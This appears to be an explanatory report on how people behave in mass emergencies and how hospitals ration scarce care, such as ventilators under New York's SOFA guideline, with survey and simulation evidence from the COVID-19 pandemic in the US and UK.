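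People in the south tower had 16 minutes between the two attacks to decide whether to leave. At about nine o'clock, an announcement told them to return to their offices. Another followed within a minute of the second impact, telling them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. One worker from a floor in the 90s had started back when a supervisor said to ignore the instruction and get out. Over 90% of the tower's survivors had begun to leave before the plane hit. That figure can't show how many people obeyed the instruction to return, because researchers could not interview those who obeyed it and died.

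### When people compete

A crush can kill people even when no one behaves selfishly, though the deaths are often taken as proof of panic. At a stadium in Accra in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd when most of the exits were locked, and 126 people died. At Hillsborough, police opened the gates to relieve a bottleneck outside and directed fans into pens that were already overcrowded. People at the back of such a crowd may not see that those in front have nowhere to go.

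The clearest example of competition in *Everyone for themselves* comes from a beach party in Brighton in 2002, where the organisers expected 60,000 people and 250,000 came. One woman saw no danger from the incoming tide and just wanted to get out with her friends. She described people barging past and said it was "like the others were the enemy". Her case suggests that people compete when they are short of space but don't feel they share a danger. However, this is only one account, and two of the other three people interviewed about the party identified strongly with the crowd.

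According to the panic theory, people compete when they can still escape but time is running out. The interviews are a weak test of this because nobody died in at least five of the 11 events, and two of those were evacuations of office towers that were never attacked. Video would be a stronger test, but footage as complete as Philpot and Levine's is rare.

A fire drill can safely create a small shortage. Kim, Song and Nie (2026), in *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, studied 124 adults in a routine drill at an educational institution outside Seoul. When the alarm sounded, the participants left five rooms, with about 20 to 30 in each, and headed for a lift that could hold 30. Afterwards they rated how much they had helped others, for instance by giving up a place in the lift, and completed questionnaires about their altruism and competitiveness.

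People with more altruistic personalities reported more helping (a correlation of 0.46). Those who wanted to beat others at all costs reported less, but this was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for the other traits. People who competed more to improve themselves also reported more helping, but their helping was less strongly linked to altruism. With each extra point of this kind of competitiveness, the increase in helping associated with one point of altruism shrank by 0.39.

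Kim and colleagues suggest that even healthy competitiveness can shift people's attention from others to their own goals. It is also possible that people who scored highly on both traits had already rated their helping near the top of the scale. The study relied on these ratings rather than a record of who gave up a place, and participants faced no real danger, so it is better evidence of how people see themselves than of how they would treat one another in a fire.

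### What belief in panic does to officials

Officials who expect a warning to cause a stampede have a reason to delay it or make it vague. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), describe event stewards and building managers who use code words such as "Inspector Sands" to keep the public from knowing about a fire. They also report that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted information about its preparations for chemical and biological attacks because it feared panic. At the World Trade Center, people lost time trying to find out what had happened, so clear information would probably have got them moving sooner.

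Belief in mass panic can affect how buildings are designed. According to *Everyone for themselves*, the idea has remained influential in computer models of crowds, with consequences for public spaces and evacuation procedures.

Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in the UK to find out who believes that people panic in emergencies. The sample included 115 police officers, 120 football stewards and 46 civilian safety professionals, such as emergency planners and coastguards, and the rest were students and members of the public. Everyone rated statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

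On average, police officers (4.07) and civilian professionals (3.86) neither agreed nor disagreed that crowds panic. Football stewards, whose job includes knowing how to evacuate the ground, agreed more strongly than any other group (5.77). But the police and civilian professionals accepted most of the ideas that make up the theory that crowds panic, including that emotion overwhelms reason in a crowd and that fear and rumour are contagious. The police rejected the idea that people become selfish (3.51).

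Across the whole sample, belief in panic explained 19% of the variation in support for withholding information. Belief that emergencies cause civil disorder explained 23% of the variation in support for coercion.

The survey may overstate how much professionals believe the myth of mass panic. People can agree with one of its statements about contagion, that false rumours spread easily through a crowd, without believing in mass panic. The link between this belief and support for coercion may also be inflated, because one of the two statements that measured that support assumed that crowds tend to panic.

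Every group, on average, opposed withholding information, and the police opposed it most strongly (2.76). Many professionals therefore seem to accept parts of the panic theory while rejecting one of the policies people use it to justify. They may act differently under pressure, since a survey records only their stated norm.

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, exaggerated beliefs about looting served to justify a military response instead of a humanitarian one, according to research that Drury and colleagues cite. In *7/7 and the promise of community resilience*, Drury and Cocking draw on the writer Rebecca Solnit's account of communities that survivors formed after Katrina and other American disasters. The authorities often treated these communities as a threat, and the National Guard sometimes suppressed them ruthlessly while trying to "restore order".

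Matthewman and Uekusa report that volunteers were credited with saving thousands of lives after Katrina, and that over 200,000 people offered shelter to strangers. Sociologists call it "elite panic" when authorities become alarmed while the public stays fairly calm. It is hard to say how many people in New Orleans suffered because of elite panic, since the flood would have slowed the rescue anyway.

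### Why the shipwreck figures look different

Women in the shipwrecks Elinder and Erixson studied survived at only about three-fifths of the men's rate, which may seem strange if people usually help one another. One reason is that many people can use the same exit in turn, but a lifeboat seat holds only one person.

If everyone can get out of a building before it becomes unsafe, letting someone go first only delays the people behind slightly. In NIST's simulations of an undamaged tower, 8,800 people needed between 52 and 71 minutes to leave, so letting one person go ahead would have delayed those behind by less than half a second on average. If a ship has too few lifeboat seats, however, some people are left behind whatever the order, and someone who gives up a seat may die.

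When time runs short, a place in the queue for an exit can matter as much as a seat in a lifeboat. If N people need to leave, r can get out each minute, and N/r is greater than the T minutes available, N − rT people are still inside at the end. On the morning of 11 September 2001, each World Trade Center tower held fewer than 9,000 people, less than half its full load of 19,800. NIST estimated that about 14,000 people would have been unable to get out if both towers had been full. We don't know how people would have behaved on the stairs if they had realised that thousands of them would run out of time.

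The two lines of research also cover different kinds of disaster. *Everyone for themselves* examines two sinkings, both with too few deaths to qualify for Elinder and Erixson's sample. The *Jupiter* sank in 1988 with over 400 people aboard, four of whom died, and the *Oceanos* sank in 1991 without any deaths. The crew of the *Oceanos* abandoned more than 500 passengers, who waited for hours until rescuers airlifted them to safety. A study of survival figures alone would not detect this desertion.

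Survival rates also depend on strength and position. In the north tower, the plane cut off the floors above the impact, so someone who had only the survival figures might conclude that the evacuation followed a strict rule of "lower floors first". The single women in the stern of the *Atlantic* were similarly cut off.

### People who cannot use the exit

The weakest can die more often even when the people around them are trying to help. About 6% of World Trade Center survivors, or roughly 1,000 people, had a condition that slowed their escape, such as a recent injury, asthma or pregnancy. Many survivors said that slow or injured people on the stairs had delayed them.

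In the north tower, 40 to 60 people with impaired mobility ended up at a rest station somewhere between the 12th and 20th floors, so that the stairs would stay clear for everyone else. According to Averill, firefighters and Port Authority police found them on the 12th floor while leaving the building. The responders were helping about 20 of the group down the stairs shortly before the tower collapsed. NIST could not establish how many of the group died.

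The rest station was in effect an allocation rule, because it let people who could walk quickly leave before those who couldn't. Taking slow walkers off the stairs lets more people leave per minute. If the tower had stood for another hour, everyone might have got out sooner this way, including the people who had to wait. But the people who waited bore almost all of the risk that the tower would fall earlier than expected.

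The standard advice to use the stairs in a fire has a similar bias, because it assumes that everyone can walk down them. In the south tower, 16% of survivors used lifts to get out. Erica Kuligowski, a researcher at NIST, said the evacuation had shown how well lifts could work as an emergency exit for people with impaired mobility (Rehab Management, 2016). Lifts designed for evacuation could let people leave without help and take their wheelchairs with them. Such lifts would not have saved the people above the impact in the north tower, where the plane destroyed both the lifts and the stairs.

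Disabled people face the same problem in floods. *Understanding vulnerability to flood-induced disasters*, a review of earlier research, reports that they are more likely to die or be injured. *Vulnerabilities of people with different types of disabilities in disasters* (2025) includes an interview with a 35-year-old woman in Vietnam who has a mobility disability. She said that without a boat, most of the mothers and children had stayed at home until the water went down. Her family might have been willing to help her, but they had no way to get her out.

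The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017, including 15 of the building's 37 disabled residents. The tower had a single staircase, and the standard advice was to stay put unless the fire reached your own flat. This rule keeps the stairs free for firefighters and the people in most danger, and it works if the building confines the fire to one flat. At Grenfell the fire spread up the exterior cladding, but the advice stayed in force for well over an hour. By then, residents had to come down through smoke, and those who couldn't walk needed other people to go through it with them.

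## How written hospital protocols rank patients

The evacuation advice for Grenfell Tower in effect determined which residents would wait, though the people who wrote it may never have seen it as a choice between lives. Planners for a severe pandemic can't avoid seeing that choice, because if there are more patients than ventilators, some people will die without one. About half of US states have published rules for choosing which patients get one. These rules form part of crisis standards of care, which formally replace normal care when a health system cannot treat everyone.

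### Who declares a shortage, and who decides

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) allow hospitals to ration ventilators only when the state government authorises it. Hospitals must first try everything else, such as cancelling non-urgent surgery and giving each member of staff more patients. The rules then apply statewide, so that a patient does not lose a ventilator in one hospital while a similar patient keeps one in the hospital next door. The guidelines are voluntary, partly because the task force wanted to be able to change them as doctors learned about a new virus.

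Hospitals can find it hard to tell when a shortage has begun. In their 2026 simulation, Walsh and colleagues started rationing once patients were using 95% of the 263 ventilators that a New York City health system had owned before the pandemic. The system actually found more machines in spring 2020 and had about 350 in use at the peak. Rationing at the simulated threshold would have taken ventilators from patients while staff could still find others.

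Once rationing starts, a triage officer or committee decides who gets a ventilator. The treating doctor examines the patient and passes on the results, but the officer never meets the patient and ideally doesn't know who it is. The task force separates these roles mainly because doctors owe loyalty to their own patients and can argue for them more freely if someone else weighs everyone's claims. It also expects one senior person with an up-to-date count of ventilators to treat similar patients alike. A single officer may burn out, though, so a hospital can appoint a committee instead, preferably with an odd number of members to avoid ties.

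This separation is incomplete because the officer relies on scores from the treating doctor. A doctor who wants to keep a patient on a ventilator could resolve a borderline score in that patient's favour. Families can appeal before a decision takes effect only if they think staff misapplied the procedure.

### The New York guideline, step by step

The task force wanted to save the most lives, and it counted a life as saved if the patient survived the illness that made the ventilator necessary, regardless of how long the patient might live afterwards. It rejected a lottery, priority for health workers, and first come, first served as the main rule, and it rejected old age as a criterion altogether. The guideline covers everyone who needs a ventilator in an acute hospital, including car crash victims, because a rule for influenza patients alone would tempt doctors to misreport diagnoses.

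The treating doctor first checks whether the patient has a condition that excludes them, meaning one that kills at once or almost at once even with aggressive treatment. Examples are a cardiac arrest that nobody witnessed, a brain injury so severe that the patient doesn't move in response to pain, and burns with a 10% or lower chance of survival. The 2007 draft also excluded people on dialysis and people with advanced cancer and a poor prognosis. The task force dropped both because neither condition reliably predicts death in the short term. A "do not resuscitate" order doesn't exclude a patient either, because it records what they want if their heart stops, not their chance of survival.

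Next comes the SOFA score, with up to 4 points for each organ system:

- **Lungs:** how much oxygen reaches the blood, relative to how much the patient is breathing in.
- **Kidneys:** the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.
- **Liver:** the level of bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears.
- **Blood clotting:** the number of platelets.
- **Brain:** how far the patient responds on the Glasgow Coma Scale.
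- **Circulation:** blood pressure, and any drugs needed to keep it up.

Failing kidneys add as many points as failing lungs. The officer converts the total into a colour. Red patients get ventilators first because they need them and are likely to benefit. Yellow patients get any that are left. Blue patients get a ventilator only if nobody else needs it, and otherwise receive other treatment or palliative care. Green patients don't need one.

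Finally, everyone on a ventilator gets a time trial, a fixed period after which the officer reassesses them. Official assessments take place after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that.

| Colour | SOFA at the start | SOFA after 48 hours | SOFA after 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 11 or less, and falling | 7 or less, and down by at least 3 since the last assessment |
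| Yellow | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, and unchanged | 7 or less, and down by 1 or 2 |
| Blue | Over 11, or an excluding condition | Over 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged, or an excluding condition | Over 11, or 7 or less and unchanged, or an excluding condition |

The third column is strict. A woman who starts with a score of 6, improves to 5 after two days and is still at 5 after five days becomes blue, and could lose her ventilator to a new arrival with a score of 7. The column also has no colour for patients who score between 8 and 11. To test the guideline, Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues (2022) had to choose one, and in *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* they treated these patients as blue.

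The officer reallocates a ventilator from one patient to another only if someone with a stronger claim is waiting. When a red patient needs a ventilator, the officer takes one from a blue patient or, if there are none, from a yellow patient. Red patients keep theirs no matter how many others are waiting. An earlier proposal by Hick and O'Laughlin would have taken the ventilator even from an improving patient whenever someone with better prospects arrived. The task force's advisers rejected this because it would have stopped doctors from treating each patient on that patient's own merits.

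For the same reason, the officer may not compare two patients of the same colour. The task force thought such comparisons would lead to "a war of all against all", and that a patient with a score of 5 does not reliably have better odds than one with a score of 6. A lottery therefore decides which of them gets a ventilator or loses one. But if one is a child and the other an adult, the child has priority, because of what the task force called a strong societal preference for saving children.

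People who permanently depend on a ventilator keep it as long as they stay at home or in a nursing home. If they go to an acute hospital, they go through triage like everyone else. Their lungs may already account for 4 points, so they would lose their red code if the illness that brought them in added 4 more. The task force acknowledged that some of them might avoid hospital for fear of losing the machine.

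### How other protocols differ

Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines for adults in 26 states. Most shared New York's starting point, and 15 of them used the SOFA score. They agreed on much less after that:

- **Exclusions:** 11 states excluded some patients in advance, in some cases for severe dementia or advanced cancer, while three advised against any such list.
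- **Life expectancy:** five states took account of illnesses that shorten life.
- **Priority groups:** four states favoured pregnant patients from the outset, three favoured health workers and other key workers, and one favoured the young.
- **Ties:** six states used age as a first tie-breaker, and five suggested first come, first served.
- **Removal:** 22 states discussed taking patients off ventilators, but Colorado allowed it only after 14 to 21 days.
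- **Who decides:** 15 states recommended a triage committee, and the other 11 did not discuss the matter.

These details can change whether a patient gets a ventilator. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) applied several states' protocols to nine patients, and no two protocols allocated the ventilators the same way.

A protocol from the University of Pittsburgh differs from New York's in most important ways. In the version that Walsh and colleagues simulated, patients with fewer points go first. A SOFA score below 6 adds one point, 6 to 8 adds two, 9 to 11 adds three and anything higher adds four. A severe long-term illness adds another four. The protocol subtracts a point for essential workers, including bus drivers and grocery workers as well as nurses, and a point for people from deprived neighbourhoods. When patients tie, those in younger age groups go first.

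Suppose three patients need a ventilator. All have more than one failing organ, and none comes from a deprived neighbourhood. The first is a retired man of 66 with cancer that doctors are treating only to relieve symptoms. The second is an accountant of 58 and the third a nurse of 35, both previously healthy.

| Patient | SOFA | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired man, 66, with cancer | 6 | Red: first | 2 + 4 = 6 points: third |
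| Accountant, 58 | 9 | Yellow: second | 3 points: second |
| Nurse, 35 | 12 | Blue: third | 4 − 1 = 3 points: first, because she is younger |

The order reverses. If the nurse's job weren't essential, she would have four points and drop behind the accountant, but she would still be ahead of the man with cancer. Under New York's protocol, she would get a ventilator only if one was spare.

Pittsburgh's ranking puts the patient with the most organ failure first, which looks perverse if the aim is to save whoever is most likely to leave hospital alive. It looks better if age and long-term illness predict death as accurately as SOFA does, or if years of life matter in addition to the number of lives saved. Researchers could test whether age and long-term illness predict death that accurately once COVID-19 had filled intensive care units.

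### Running the rules on COVID-19 patients

None of the 26 state guidelines discussed whether anyone had validated it. New York hospitals did not put the state's guideline into effect in the spring of 2020, so researchers could test it on patients who had all received ventilators.

At three hospitals in New York City, researchers drew a random sample of 205 from the 1,002 adults who went on ventilators between 25 March and 29 April 2020. Under the guideline's SOFA rules, 117 of the 205 (57%) would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one, yet 28 of those 117 survived. Only 16 patients were in the blue category, the lowest priority, at the start. At 48 hours 95 were, 60 of them because they had not improved enough. Most of the harm therefore came from reassessment during the time trial rather than from the initial triage.

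The guideline did identify sicker patients. About 24% of those it would have turned away survived, compared with 42% of the others. If all 117 ventilators had gone to new patients who survived at the higher rate, about 48 would have lived instead of 28. But this gain of 20 lives assumes that 117 such patients were waiting, and staff would have had to refuse or remove 117 people to achieve it.

In 2022, Walsh and colleagues found a worse result among 884 COVID-19 patients from another New York health system. The rules would have withheld or withdrawn a ventilator from 742 patients (84%), 280 of whom actually survived. Only 65 of the roughly 360 actual survivors would have kept their ventilator until they recovered. The figures show whom the rules would select, but they overstate the effect of a real shortage, because the simulation took every blue patient off the ventilator whether or not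 anyone was waiting for it.

The protocol's main fault seems to be its timing. Of the patients who were red at the start, 46% survived, compared with 34% of those who turned blue at 48 hours, so giving the blue patients' ventilators to new red patients might have saved lives. By day five, the survival rate among patients who turned blue was also 46%, so a swap would have gained nothing. By day seven it was 69%, although this figure covers only 49 people. Each new patient would also have faced the same reassessment two days later, so the hospital could have moved a ventilator from one patient to the next without giving any of them time to recover.

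A ventilator trial that is long enough for one disease can be far too short for another. The task force had chosen reassessments at 48 and 120 hours to suit influenza, but the median time on a ventilator in this group was 10.2 days. When the researchers moved the first reassessment from day two to day five, simulated survivors rose from 65 to 97. In a much larger pre-pandemic group, whose patients typically needed a ventilator for about two days, the same rules would have turned away only 4.7% at the first reassessment, compared with 60% in this group.

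Patients with a score above 11 at 48 hours survived less often (19%) than those classed as blue because a low score had risen slightly (48%). New York's lottery would treat both groups alike. In later work, Walsh and colleagues tested a version that takes ventilators from the patients with the highest scores first.

Researchers often measure how well a score predicts death by the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one patient who died and one who survived, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the one who died had the higher score, counting ties as half:

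AUC = P(score of the dead > score of the survivor) + ½ P(scores equal)

A score that predicted deaths perfectly would have an AUC of 1, and a coin toss would have 0.5. In one study of COVID-19 patients who needed ventilators, SOFA had an AUC of 0.59. This means that in 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA would give the patient who died the higher score about 59 times. Researchers also tested several types of protocol on 2,272 ventilated patients in STOP-COVID, a study of critically ill people across the United States. They found that the protocols distinguished patients who survived from those who died only modestly well, and that adding long-term illnesses helped a little.

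All of these patients were ill enough to need a ventilator and well enough for doctors to offer one. Patients in such a group are harder to rank with any score than patients across a whole hospital, but this is the group in which an officer would have to use one.

### Race and the number of lives saved

Earlier research found that SOFA overpredicts deaths among Black patients. If, for example, half of the white patients with a score of 10 died but only 40% of the Black patients with that score did, a rule that treated them all alike would rank the Black patients too low for their chances of survival. The score's creatinine component may be part of the cause. According to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024), Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 to reduce racial bias attributed to that component.

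Two other results seem more reassuring, but neither contradicts the earlier research. Walsh and colleagues found no significant racial difference in who would have lost a ventilator. The University of Miami's *Study Points to Importance of Crisis Standards of Care for Equitable Allocation* reports that a hospital's priority score did not appear to disadvantage Black or Hispanic patients in a group of 1,127. If Black patients with a given score are more likely to survive than white patients with the same score, a protocol can turn both groups away equally often and still turn away more Black patients who would have lived.

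Herington and colleagues compared whole protocols, using 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. Their main simulation had one ventilator for every two patients. They paired patients at random, used each protocol to choose who in each pair got the ventilator, and assumed the other died. The table shows how many more lives each protocol saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

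| Protocol | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White | Extra life-years, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest ten-year age band first | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 3,419 |
| Colorado (SOFA, illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 2,681 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 842 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 409 |
| Maryland (SOFA in four bands, and illnesses) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 423 |

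Here, the age rule saved both the most lives and the most life-years, because age predicted survival well. Survival fell from 93% among patients under 25 to 50% among the oldest. Ethicists often assume that these two goals conflict. They can still conflict in a choice between two patients, as they did for the man of 68 and the nurse of 28 when only one ventilator was available, even if they don't conflict on average.

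New York's rule did little better than a lottery, probably because it usually relied on one. About 86% of the patients had a SOFA score of 7 or less, so most of them were placed in the red group, where ventilators were allocated by lottery. Using the exact score saved a few more lives, which counts against the task force's view that small differences in SOFA are meaningless. Still, all of these gains were small. The lottery saved 363 patients per 1,000 and the age rule saved 392. With perfect foresight, a hospital could in principle have saved 500 by giving every ventilator to a patient who would survive.

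The protocols that saved the most lives also produced the most unequal gains. Black and Hispanic patients gained the most from the age rule because they were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for white patients. Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality would be "levelling down", because it would deny large gains to Black and Hispanic patients for little benefit to white ones.

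That label doesn't quite fit, because white patients did better under New York's rule than under any other. In a group of this size and make-up, switching from New York's rule to the age rule would have saved about 70 Black and Hispanic patients, but about 25 more white patients would have died. Someone can reasonably favour the switch, but the patients it would harm are mostly old.

The result also may not hold elsewhere. It comes from one of the city's two hospital systems, and poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the other. Several earlier simulations found that protocols disadvantaged Black patients. The Rochester simulation also did not include time trials, which caused most of the harm in the New York City studies.

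### Is a poor score better than a doctor's judgement?

Defenders of these protocols accept that SOFA is a weak predictor. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law cited studies from the 2009 influenza pandemic that cast doubt on it, but kept it pending a better tool. Defenders argue that having no rule would be worse, because exhausted doctors would have to choose between their own patients, and the outcome could depend on which doctor was on duty or on unstated prejudices. Walsh and colleagues, whose results are among the strongest evidence against New York's guideline, defend an objective score on the same grounds and add that it may spare staff some distress.

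None of these studies compares a protocol with doctors' unaided judgement. They compare protocols with lotteries, with each other or with what happened when everyone got a ventilator. Researchers would need to know which patients doctors would have turned away, and the records don't contain this because the doctors did not have to choose. A score with an AUC of 0.59 ranks patients only a little better than chance, so experienced doctors may well do better. They may also do worse for some groups of patients, which would be hard to detect.

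The better argument for a written rule is that people can check it. Researchers could test New York's guideline on thousands of patients, find that its first time trial was too short for COVID-19, and estimate how many more people would survive with a longer one. They could also find that ranking patients by exact score worked better than sorting them into three colours. Nobody can test a doctor's private judgement this way. But checking a rule helps only if somebody acts on the results, and New York's guideline had been public for more than four years before COVID-19 patients showed how badly its timetable could fit.

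## What hospitals did when intensive care ran short

Hospitals in a real shortage have seldom used protocols like New York's. Far more often, their staff have practised informal rationing, withholding or diluting care because of scarcity without any declared rule.

Doctors at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans had to invent an order of evacuation in August 2005, when flooding after Hurricane Katrina cut off the hospital. Sheri Fink, a physician and journalist, reconstructed what happened in *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009). As the water rose on the Tuesday, a group of doctors agreed that newborns in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults should leave first, and patients with "do not resuscitate" orders last.

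The doctor who suggested evacuating patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last told Fink that they had the least to lose. But such an order doesn't indicate how long a patient will live, as New York's task force recognised, and it doesn't mean the patient has refused to be rescued from a flood.

By Wednesday the backup generators had failed, and the doctors reversed most of their evacuation order. Patients who could sit up or walk became 1s and left first. Sicker patients who needed more help became 2s. Patients whom doctors judged very ill, and everyone with a "do not resuscitate" order, became 3s and would go last.

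The change can be defended, because once the lifts stopped, staff had to carry patients who couldn't walk, and they might have got several others out in the time it took to move one very sick person. But the hospital went from favouring the sickest to favouring the healthiest within about a day, and only the patients with "do not resuscitate" orders kept the same priority throughout.

Searchers later removed 45 bodies from the building. Fink concluded that staff had injected at least 17 patients with morphine, the sedative midazolam or both while rescuers were emptying the hospital. A grand jury declined to indict the doctor the state had arrested over the deaths. Nobody can say how many of the 45 would have lived if patients had been evacuated in a different order, because many were gravely ill and the heat inside was extreme.

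### American hospitals during the pandemic

By 2020, many American hospitals had a plan for deciding which patients would get scarce care, and a committee to carry it out. Catherine Butler and her colleagues interviewed 61 clinicians that spring for *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The clinicians were already adapting to shortages while their institutions were planning for a formal crisis. Butler and her colleagues concluded that shortages can cause problems long before anyone declares a crisis, and that hospitals should plan for those problems too.

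Butler's group later interviewed another 23 clinicians about the period from December 2020 to December 2021. The interviews suggested that leaving rationing to a triage officer may be unworkable, especially when a crisis lasts for months, because frontline staff ended up making the choices anyway. Neither set of interviews shows how common this was, since clinicians who had seen rationing were probably more likely to agree to talk about it.

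A few states declared crisis standards of care. Idaho activated them for its northern hospitals on 7 September 2021 and for the whole state nine days later. The declaration allowed hospitals to ration care but didn't impose a single ranking on every patient in Idaho. The state left each hospital to apply its own policy as needed and said that not all of them would have to.

Providence Alaska Medical Center in Anchorage adopted crisis standards in the same month. That October, The New York Times described a night there when one intensive care bed was about to come free. Several patients already in the hospital needed it, as did someone in a remote community who had to be flown in for emergency surgery. The doctors discussed it and decided that they had a better chance of saving one of the patients in the emergency department. The patient in the remote community died.

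The doctors made the choice that most written protocols would have led to, but they had to compare the patients themselves, in the middle of the night. Distance may also have counted against the patient who died, because a bed reserved for someone arriving by plane stays empty until the plane lands.

### Britain drafts a rule and shelves it

The British government came close to adopting a national allocation rule in March 2020. On 20 March the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance, published an algorithm for critical care decisions that prompted doctors to consider frailty, using a scale designed for people over 65. Representatives of people with learning disabilities gave notice of a legal challenge, because someone who needs help with daily tasks can score as frail even in good health. NICE amended the wording within 48 hours.

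The NICE algorithm contained no threshold for refusing anyone. On 21 March the health department convened a separate group to work out what should happen if the beds ran out. Its members were a professor of healthcare law, a former head of the family doctors' professional body, and Ganesh Suntharalingam, an intensive care consultant. *Intensive care* (Summers and Suntharalingam, 2024), an expert report for the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes what the group proposed. Suntharalingam co-wrote the report, so when it defends the proposal, he is partly assessing his own work.

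The group built its proposal on CRITCON, a scale on which intensive care staff report how much strain their unit is under. Clinicians had devised it during the 2009 influenza pandemic, after a suggestion that Britain adopt a Canadian triage system based on the SOFA score failed to win support. They wanted to stop any single hospital from being overwhelmed, and summed up the approach as "no one triages until everyone triages". If every unit reported its strain honestly, the busiest could send patients to the others, and all of them could add capacity and cancel operations together.

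Under the 2020 draft, a hospital would have gone through these steps:

1. At CRITCON levels 0 to 3, while any critical care capacity remained, doctors would decide about each patient in the usual way.
2. A hospital that was filling up would expand its unit and transfer patients elsewhere.
3. Only when all accessible capacity had gone, at level 4, could the government or the National Health Service (NHS) declare an emergency and authorise prioritisation.
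4. Doctors would then rank patients who needed the same bed by their probability of surviving and benefiting.

A decision aid would have helped with the ranking. An early version gave patients points for age, frailty and existing illnesses. After consulting age and disability groups and the department's ethics advisers, the working group replaced the points with written criteria. It also changed the frailty assessment to avoid disadvantaging people with a stable disability, and removed some pictures of frail people that could seem demeaning.

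The draft was much narrower than New York's guideline. The group's brief did not cover taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, or turning patients away to keep free beds for others. Because of the first omission, patients who already had a bed would have kept it, so the ranking would have applied only to beds not already taken on a first come, first served basis. That would have spared staff the worst task in the New York protocol, but it would not have helped a patient with excellent prospects who fell ill a day after the last bed was filled.

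On 28 March, a week after the group began, officials told its chair that they no longer expected critical care to run out and would issue no guidance. Someone then gave the press an early draft of the decision aid that still included the points. According to Summers and Suntharalingam, the leak did not influence the decision not to issue guidance, which officials had already made.

The Intensive Care Society, a professional body, published the full framework itself in April. The Royal College of Physicians and several critical care networks endorsed it. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, declined to endorse it. So did the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, although it thought guidance was essential and had called on the health department and the NHS to publish a very similar document. Doctors therefore had no official authority to follow the framework,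 although they could read it.

### Who was turned away

Summers and Suntharalingam write that, throughout the pandemic, doctors in all four nations of the UK were supposed to admit patients to intensive care on the usual clinical grounds, and to find a bed in another hospital if their own was full. But they think it likely that exhausted staff applied different thresholds, consciously or not.

The public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett commissioned a survey from IFF Research, which questioned 1,683 health workers in May and June 2024 about escalation of care, meaning moving a patient to a higher level of care. This covered calling an ambulance, sending someone to hospital, and admitting them to a ward or to critical care. Of those surveyed, 58% said that a lack of resources had prevented some patients from being escalated in at least one of the first two waves, and 41%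 said that this had happened at least weekly.

About a third said their employer had told them which groups of patients not to escalate (32% in the first wave and 33% in the second). Answers varied widely by job.

| Job | Saw patients who could not be escalated, first wave | Received employer's instructions on groups not to escalate, either wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and emergency doctors | 68% | 32% |
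| Paramedics | 59% | 55% |
| Hospital ward doctors | 56% | 24% |
| General practitioners (GPs) | 52% | 28% |
| Critical care nurses | 49% | 28% |
| Critical care doctors | 48% | 17% |

Paramedics were more than three times as likely as critical care doctors to have received such instructions. The official group had spent its week working on how to allocate the last intensive care bed, but much of the rationing seems to have happened earlier, at the hospital's front door or in the patient's home. One paramedic recalled that some people weren't escalated "because we wanted to save bed space for those that might survive". Another had been advised to leave patients at home with oxygen levels that would have been considered too low before the pandemic.

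Turning people away early also makes it less likely that a formal rule will ever come into force, because if paramedics and GPs keep enough people out of hospital, intensive care never fills up and nobody declares an emergency. An accident and emergency doctor in north-west England described a perceived need to limit admissions in case the hospital was overwhelmed, and thought that "some borderline escalation patients were denied care" they would have received before the pandemic. The working group had excluded this practice from its brief.

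The people making these choices had little of the protection that protocols recommend. GPs (84%) and paramedics (73%) were the most likely to decide alone. Only 24% of all those surveyed felt well supported in these decisions by national health authorities, compared with 54% by their employer.

Even the doctors involved couldn't always separate scarcity from medical judgement. A critical care doctor in Wales said that colleagues had learned which patients died of Covid-19 despite intensive care, and had stopped admitting them. That is ordinary clinical reasoning, but the doctor added that the unit didn't have enough space to "give people a go" when their chances were remote, and might have tried if it had. The notes for such a patient could truthfully say that intensive care was unlikely to help, without mentioning that the hospital might have tried it in a quieter month. Software trained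 on those notes couldn't detect that the shortage had affected the decision.

The 58% figure may be unreliable. Only 4% of the health workers whom IFF Research emailed replied, and more than half of the sample came through links that ambulance services, professional bodies and colleagues shared. People with bad memories of the pandemic had more reason to answer, and respondents were recalling events from three or four years earlier. Paramedics made up a third of the sample, but excluding them would only lower the figure to about 56%.

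The figure counts staff, not patients. Several staff may have been describing the same patient, and a paramedic who saw one case in a year counts the same as one who saw a case every day. The employers' instructions are also hard to interpret, because leaving mildly ill people at home may be sound medicine in a pandemic. Still, among staff who had seen escalation fail, 81% agreed that it happened to more patients than in the year before the pandemic, and 71% agreed that the patients affected were more severely ill. These answers would be surprising if crews following the instructions had left only mildly ill people at home.

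The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, published on 19 March 2026, concluded that the health service "coped, but only just". It found that some people were not admitted to hospital when they should have been, and that some were not admitted to intensive care despite being seriously ill.

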